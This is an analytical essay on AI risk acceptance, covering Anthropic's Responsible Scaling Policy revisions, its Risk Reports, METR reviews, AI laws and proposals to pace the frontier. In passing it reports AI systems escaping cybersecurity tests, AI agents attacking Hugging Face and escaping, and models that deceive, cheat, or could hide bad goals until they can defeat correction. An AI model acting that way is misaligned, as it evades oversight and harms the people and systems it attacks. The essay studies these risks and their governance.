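Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The promise was about absolute risk, so the company would have to stop if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors were doing.

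Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards, but never set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. In practice, the acceptable risk was whatever remained once those safeguards were in place. Anthropic described the third level in detail and activated it in May 2025, but left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

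By early 2026 Anthropic often could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. The models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but its results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Automated research posed a similar problem. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

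Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic (2026) gave this ambiguity as one reason, because uncertain results had made a weak case for action by other companies and governments. It also said that governments had moved slowly, and that it might be impossible for any company to meet the higher levels' requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the missing levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

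The explanation is candid, but Anthropic still dropped its promise to stop when keeping it was about to become expensive. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. One purpose of the original promise was to put pressure on the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023, lists getting developers to work urgently on safeguards as the first goal. A company that may not train a model until certain safeguards exist has a strong reason to build them quickly, but only if its staff believe it would stop.

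### Version 3 and the move to marginal risk

Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed separately what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low". It does not commit to meeting the industry-wide standards alone.

The two lists differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Under the industry list, a company should be able to make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could do so either. It should also have an argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic's own list contains ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published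 reports on the results. Anthropic could complete its own list and still be unable to make the arguments on the industry list.

The company reasons that the total risk is what matters to society, and that pausing alone might increase it. It has therefore made its promises to delay depend on what competitors do. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

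| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
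| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless, which is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, but this statement of intent leaves it free to continue.

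In the earlier example of three developers, each could say that its system added less than 3 percentage points of risk, although the total chance of extinction was 89%. A rule based on marginal risk could approve all three. Anthropic has adopted some protections against this. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that states the absolute risk each threat still poses after safeguards. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

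If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is probably the strongest check in the policy, because it gives a veto to trustees who do not profit from the model. But it depends on the company recognising that its argument rests on marginal risk, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. It also does not apply if the company rates the absolute risk as low and justifies the decision on that basis.

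Each report must also contain a risk-benefit determination, explaining whether and why the benefits justify the risks. This resembles the break-even rule in the previous section, but Anthropic has no set formula for it and does not have to say whose benefits count. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed the benefits of operating as a frontier AI company, such as favouring especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. These are mostly reasons for Anthropic to exist, and they would apply about equally to a safe model and a dangerous one, so they can't show that the benefits of releasing a particular model outweigh its risks.

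GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gave a mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It valued the new reports for their transparency, although they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also thought Anthropic was better off being honest about its constraints than keeping promises it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The honesty is an improvement because outsiders can plan better around a weak promise that a company will keep than around a strong one it will drop, but it does not lower the risk itself.

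### Thresholds that keep changing

Anthropic issued five versions of the new policy between February and July 2026. It revised the threshold for automated research in April and July, and the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. Anthropic's list of versions, last updated on 2 December 2026, still shows version 3.4, from July, as current.

The research threshold shows why definitions are difficult. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times what they cost now. AI can also cross it by causing a "dramatic acceleration", in which progress runs at twice the earlier rate and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate,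 one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The reasoning is that progress may then stay steady instead of each advance speeding up the next. The change is sensible, but it narrows the threshold, and Anthropic made it while its models were approaching that threshold.

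Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance. He would still let companies change their rules, since a company that could never relax its rules would never write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a company is about to cross a threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good decisions about which models to release.

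### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered its models as of 15 July. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, explains that the company also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before because its best tests had stopped detecting improvements.

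The report also disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", which Anthropic was using internally and had no plans to release. On one measure of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for another recent model, Mythos 5. Using a model internally can matter as much as selling it, because a misaligned model inside an AI company could interfere with the training and testing of its successors. Outsiders learned about Model 2 only after Anthropic had decided to use it.

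Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misalignment through a series of claims. It distinguishes misalignment the company knows about from misalignment it has not found. The latter could be pervasive (appearing in many situations) or context-dependent (appearing only in particular ones).

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
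| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment that nobody has found | Low |
| Safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
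| Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

For each kind of misalignment, Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss

This is the same method as multiplying the steps of a scenario, but it uses words in place of numbers, and the words can mean very different levels of risk. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1%, an undetected misalignment would lead to catastrophe 10% of the time without safeguards, and "somewhat likely" means that safeguards prevent 60% of the catastrophes. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1 in 2,500. If "very unlikely" instead means 5% and misalignment would lead to catastrophe half the time, the risk is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1%. Both sets of numbers are invented and fit Anthropic's wording, but the second risk is 25 times the first.

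Anthropic concluded that its claims implied a very low risk, then raised the rating to "low" because it was uncertain about them. This follows the advice of Ord and colleagues to allow for the chance that an argument is flawed. But Anthropic acknowledges that if its models do have strong covert capabilities, contrary to one of its claims, many of the others would fail too, which would be a common-cause failure in the safety argument.

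Mowshowitz also doubts that the company would notice misbehaviour as reliably as it assumes. The company found the three escapes from its cybersecurity tests only when the events at OpenAI prompted a review. He still agrees with the "low" rating for present models.

The report also corrected an earlier mistake. For eleven months, Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic did not know this when it rated the risk in February, and it has now retroactively worsened that rating. The company deserves credit for publishing the mistake, but for months it had judged the risk acceptable partly because of a safeguard that was not fully in place.

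A "low" rating for Anthropic's July models is consistent with the estimate by Evan Hubinger, who works at the company, of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Most of the danger in his estimate presumably comes from models that don't exist yet. Anthropic could therefore truthfully rate one model after another as low-risk in its Risk Reports while moving towards systems that its own staff consider very dangerous. It must describe its plans for monitoring and reducing future risks, but it does not have to estimate how large those risks are.

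### What METR disputed

METR had already reviewed the first Risk Report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research. Like the calculations about igniting the atmosphere, Anthropic's assessment probably reached the right answer through a procedure that was not good enough to rely on.

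The disagreement over the August report was more serious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Part of the dispute concerns what Anthropic told the public. Its published report said that AI was speeding up the company's progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement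 was probably accurate, but it left out how close the company was to a limit that matters under its own policy.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much wider access to the company's data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. A threshold of 2 lies inside that range, so even an evaluator with unusual access could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed it.

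Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic had just told investors, in its share sale documents, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met it. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

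Under the old policy, crossing a threshold meant Anthropic needed stronger safeguards before it could go further. Under version 3.4, the main automatic consequence is more scrutiny. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers highly capable models and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The promises to delay also apply, but only in the competitive situations described above.

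Outside review has its own limits. The published assessment leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing the details could increase the risk, but the public has to trust METR's account of the missing evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full version.

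The terms of the reviews have also varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and that the company had the right to veto publication of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones it accepts. The current policy sets better terms for mandatory reviews. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

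### Standards at other companies

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels of capability. Before release, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards that have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

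What counts as acceptable depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. Even before that, it can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a given level. When OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the model had crossed the Critical threshold for cyber ability, while Axios reported that OpenAI could not rule this out. OpenAI paused the work before settling the question, so in this case an ambiguous result led to more caution.

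In November 2026 OpenAI moved towards safety cases. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework already calls for one when a model reaches a "critical capability level", to show that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Anthropic now prefers arguments to fixed lists of safeguards because it found the lists too rigid for future models.

A good safety case states its assumptions so that reviewers can challenge each one. Staff following a checklist can add every listed safeguard and still miss a danger that nobody listed. But an outsider can check whether a company has installed a filter much more easily than whether its argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. A safety case also needs a target, because an engineer can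 argue equally carefully that the risk of extinction is below 1% or below one in a billion, and the method doesn't determine which is safe enough.

Audits of the frameworks have found the same gap. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older safety-critical industries, and found that hardly any company stated its risk tolerance in numbers. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers favour a halt, complains that no company's framework specifies how much residual risk is acceptable.

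Audits like these measure what companies have written, so a company could raise its score by publishing a better document and then ignoring it. The missing risk tolerance still matters in practice, because without a stated limit nobody outside the company can say whether a decision to release a model broke the company's rules.

### What the laws require

The European Union comes closest to regulating the acceptance decision itself. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Companies that sign the Code must define acceptance criteria for each such risk, including loss of control. These criteria are normally measurable tiers of capability. Companies must justify them, apply them with a safety margin for uncertainty, and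 continue developing or release a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

The Code therefore requires each company to set its own standard. A company may express its risk estimates in words and doesn't have to name a maximum probability of extinction. Still, the obligation to stop if the risk is unacceptable is closer to Anthropic's old promise than to its new policy. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, might try to define acceptable risk by comparison with competitors' models, and the EU's AI Office would then have to decide whether to object.

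California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, and how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the law sets no limit on how much risk can remain.

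Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with statutory requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats, while the framework uses California's definition, which starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. The promises most relevant to extinction are therefore largely in the voluntary policy.

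New York came closer to setting a substantive limit. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A court might have had to decide what level of risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. The enacted law mainly requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

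| Law or code | Sets an acceptable level of risk | Makes the company set its own standard | Makes the company stop if the risk is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes, with a justification and a safety margin | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | No | Partly, because it must disclose its thresholds and how it assesses them | Only if its own framework says so |
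| New York's RAISE Act as enacted | No | Partly, in much the same way as California | Only if its own framework says so |

Under all three, the company decides first what is acceptable. Suppose a developer published and followed a rule that permitted a 1% chance of extinction. The AI Office could reject that rule as inadequate, and the AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or recall a model. California's attorney general could punish the developer for breaking its rule or lying about it, but SB 53 gives no power to block the model on the grounds that 1% is too high.

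## The case for reducing risk step by step

Many people who think AI could kill everyone still want companies to keep building it, with better safeguards at each stage. They argue that developers learn how to make AI safe by working with it, that if a careful company stopped, careless ones would take the lead, and that governments might pass modest rules now but would not pass a ban. In autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made these arguments while also calling for slower development.

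### Learning from existing models

Some people picture the development of AI as a roll of the dice, with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects this picture because developers can change the odds. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The chance of a catastrophe depends on how developers train, test and control their models.
2. Developers learn to do these things well by working with real models.
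3. Most of what they learn still works on the next, more capable model.
4. Building AI in stages, with enough time to learn at each one, therefore makes the most powerful systems safer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that even an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He did not always see a use for extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which gives researchers something to study.

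OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports the argument. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company extended its monitoring, which caught September's escape much faster.

The argument is weakest at its third step. Researchers can correct a model only if they catch it misbehaving and it can't stop them. A model able to defeat correction might behave well until it no longer had to, and its developers would then discover their mistake too late to act on it. Their methods would have passed tests only on models too weak to defeat them. Amodei's comparison with bacteria adds to this worry, because if studying the models of 2023 revealed little about those of 2026, studying today's models may reveal little about superintelligence.

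A defender can reply that the steps can be small. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use the previous one, which they know well, to help monitor the new one. They can also deliberately train a model to hide a bad goal and check whether their methods find it. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan to build automated researchers that work under human supervision and use each generation of AI to make the next one safer and easier to control.

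This reply is reasonable, but it has to hold at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation brings a 2% chance that the old lessons fail and the result is fatal. Over ten generations, the total risk would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If more time for study cut the chance to 0.5% per generation, the total would be about 5%.

The steps also have to stay small, and Amodei called for a slowdown partly because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors, which made the steps larger. The case for learning by iteration therefore supports slow development more strongly than it supports the pace of 2026.

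In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that careless developers can make the risk much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that competent work and moderate caution will be enough for future systems.

### When a lone pause raises the risk

If Anthropic alone stopped training new models, other companies would probably reach the same capabilities before long. Those companies would then decide how the most powerful systems are built, and if they are less careful than Anthropic, the total risk would rise.

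A small model shows when this is true. Two developers are racing to build the first AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future. If the careful developer gets there first, the risk of extinction is a. If the careless one does, it is b. The careful developer has a chance s of being first, so if both continue, the total risk is

s × a + (1 − s) × b

If the careful developer stops for good, the careless one is certain to be first. But it may now take more time, or face new rules, so that its risk falls by some amount d. The total risk is then b − d. The pause lowers the total only if

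d > s × (b − a)

All the numbers in the table are invented. In the second row and the last two, the rival slows down a little and its risk falls to 25%.

| Situation | Chance that the careful developer is first | Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk before the pause | Total if both continue | Total after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival carries on as before | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
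| The rival slows down a little | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| The pause leads to strict rules for the rival | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| The "careful" developer is only slightly more careful | 50% | 25% | 30% | 27.5% | 25% |
| The careful developer is unlikely to be first | 10% | 10% | 30% | 28% | 25% |

A company might also pause in the hope of persuading everyone else to join an agreement. Suppose an agreement would cut the total risk to 5%, but without one the rival would carry on and the risk would be 30%. If continuing carries a 20% risk, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of an agreement is above 40%. Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on its safety policy, thinks a lone pause in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and recruit, but he can imagine later circumstances in which it would be a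 good idea.

A short delay is easier to justify than a permanent stop. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei considers this a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the first row of the table, suppose a delay halves the careful developer's own risk to 5% but lowers its chance of being first from 50% to 45%. The total risk would fall from 20% to about 18.8%. If that chance fell below 40%, the delay would increase the total risk.

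Any company can use the lone-pause argument, and each probably believes it is the careful developer, though they can't all be right. A company that thinks its own risk is 10% when it is really 25% will conclude that it should continue in a case where stopping would lower the total risk. Continuing also puts pressure on other companies. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety requires it to race towards superintelligence, which leads others to race too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

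Amodei answers that a careful company improves its rivals by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. In the model, this lowers b while both developers continue. Amodei admits that a leading company has more of this influence but also speeds up the field. Outsiders cannot easily measure which effect is larger.

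The model is no reason to oppose a pause that binds every developer, since nobody would be left to take the lead. A company that cites its careless rivals should want rules that bind them. Amodei does want such rules, but still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", for reasons separate from the lone-pause argument. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

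### Rules that governments will pass

Legislatures have passed laws that make AI companies publish safety policies and report incidents, but no legislature has halted the development of more capable AI. Supporters argue that these modest laws give officials and auditors the experience and information they would need for stricter ones. If so, even people who want a halt should support modest laws now.

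Lehane makes this case on behalf of OpenAI, which wants Congress to act even if the first law is imperfect. In September 2026 the company endorsed four California bills, on matters such as independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, and said it had changed its mind about some of them because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. It also hopes states will adopt similar rules until Congress makes them national law. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies would also build capacity, since they could check whether companies kept to any stricter limits governments adopted later.

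But a modest law can also prevent a stronger one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft House bill that would override state AI laws for three years, and reports a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from that September that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state laws. Even a law that left state laws in place could lead legislators to believe they had dealt with the problem.

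Amodei replies that the law should set a minimum. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies that comply to remain open to lawsuits for harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. This would deal with the legal obstacle, but politicians could still lose interest after passing a law.

### The dispute over conditional commitments

The safety policies that companies adopted from 2023 were an early test of the political argument. Karnofsky helped METR develop them as conditional commitments, under which a company would delay a dangerous model until its safeguards were ready. He expected far more people to support a conditional pause than an immediate one, and hoped governments would build on the companies' commitments.

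In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, and Karnofsky defended the change in a public exchange. He said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and that the original proposal let a company continue if a less careful rival was pressing ahead, as long as it said so openly. He thought the old policy worked when it set a difficult but achievable target, as when it pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic could have met the next level's requirements in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, and Karnofsky thought this prospect was distorting the company's risk assessments.

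The critics mainly complained that the policy was not a real commitment and that the approach had used up people and money. One said Anthropic employees had stated more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argued that a promise a company can rewrite whenever it likes is not a commitment. One critic estimated that about 60% of AI safety talent and funding had gone into evaluations and conditional commitments, when campaigners could have been pressing governments to limit the size of training runs. Another participant thought this figure was too high.

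Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no interest among policymakers in limiting training runs, and that the lack of political will was therefore an even bigger problem for those who wanted an immediate pause. A critic answered that political will can change, and that AI companies help create it through what they tell the public. On this view, Anthropic should have been saying loudly that a pause was possible and desirable.

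Later events support part of each view. By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown, citing the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. No company's conditional commitment had caused this change. But METR, which had developed these policies and tested models for dangerous abilities, was able to investigate the attack within weeks. The years of modest work produced useful expertise but no commitment that companies kept under pressure.

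### What pacing would require

Pacing is more ambitious than the earlier safety policies because it aims to slow the whole field. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the commentator Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to keeping the brakes in working order and not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can switch off.

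In a September essay, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

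The November essay turned this plan into five principles for American legislation on companies at or near the frontier. The table is based on Parekh's (2026) account of them in *AI*.

| Principle | What it would require | Where someone must judge what risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | After the assessment, which only supplies information |
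| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with a power to block training or release | In the standard for blocking a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each company, with access like an employee's | In deciding what to do about their reports |
| A speed limit on AI that improves AI | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to build the next | In the length of the wait |
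| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match | In deciding what counts as a match |

None of the five principles limits the probability of extinction. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. An Anthropic draft bill came closer to a standard. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. This threshold covers the size of the harm but not its likelihood. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and a model with a one-in-ten chance both threaten more than 50 deaths, so an official would still have to decide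 whether to block both.

The speed limit could matter a lot even though it doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. To take invented numbers, suppose the first in a series of models takes 120 days to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before because better AI is doing the work. Ten generations would then take about 240 days, and most would arrive in the last few weeks.

| Wait before each new model may help to build the next | Time for ten generations |
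|---|---|
| None | 240 days |
| 14 days | 366 days |
| 60 days | 780 days |
| 90 days | 1,050 days |

The calculation assumes that work on the next model stops during each wait. A developer could keep using its older models, so the real delay would be shorter. It might also try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significant". Still, a minimum wait prevents the time between generations from shrinking towards zero. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In this example, it adds only about four months over ten generations.

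Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels, but thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A delay that long would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back. Even if the plan succeeded, considerable risk might remain. In the estimates described earlier, Greenblatt gave a 13% chance of an AI takeover when a government-backed effort gains one to three years for safety.

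### The limits proposed by OpenAI's leaders

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits of their own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

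Their reasoning also applies to well-trained models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their view that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This strengthens the objection to learning by iteration, because developers could learn everything about alignment and still be unable to supervise the system.

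To measure progress, they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, on average, its perplexity is eight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI also calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

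The test for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does. This is a sensible place to begin because other safeguards depend on someone noticing a problem. But Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

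They also say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Nobody can show that the risk of losing control is zero, so the promise leaves open how much risk they would accept. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is probably right if the companies decide for themselves when the limits may loosen, but the criticism is too harsh if an independent body decides.

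### Whether safeguards can make the outcome worse

Everyone in these debates seems to agree that a safeguard at least does no harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, dispute even that. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her to climb higher without preventing the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a death. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

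1. AI is certain to fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.
5. People should therefore not add safety measures to AI.

The three philosophers present this as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

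An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works and how much it depends on the first premise. Suppose a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, and the toll of a failure doubles each year as AI grows more powerful, up to the whole population of 8 billion. Safeguards lower the yearly chance of failure. The table gives the expected deaths from the first failure.

| Yearly chance of failure | Development continues until AI fails | Development ends safely after three years |
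|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13,000 | 12,500 |
| 60% | 30,000 | 14,600 |
| 10% | 1.1 billion | 6,000 |
| 1% | 6.6 billion | 690 |

In the middle column, better safeguards lead to far more deaths because they only postpone an inevitable failure. In the right-hand column, where development stops after three years, good safeguards save many lives because a failure may not happen in that time. Weak safeguards can still do harm there, since cutting the yearly chance of failure from 80% to 60% slightly raises the expected death toll.

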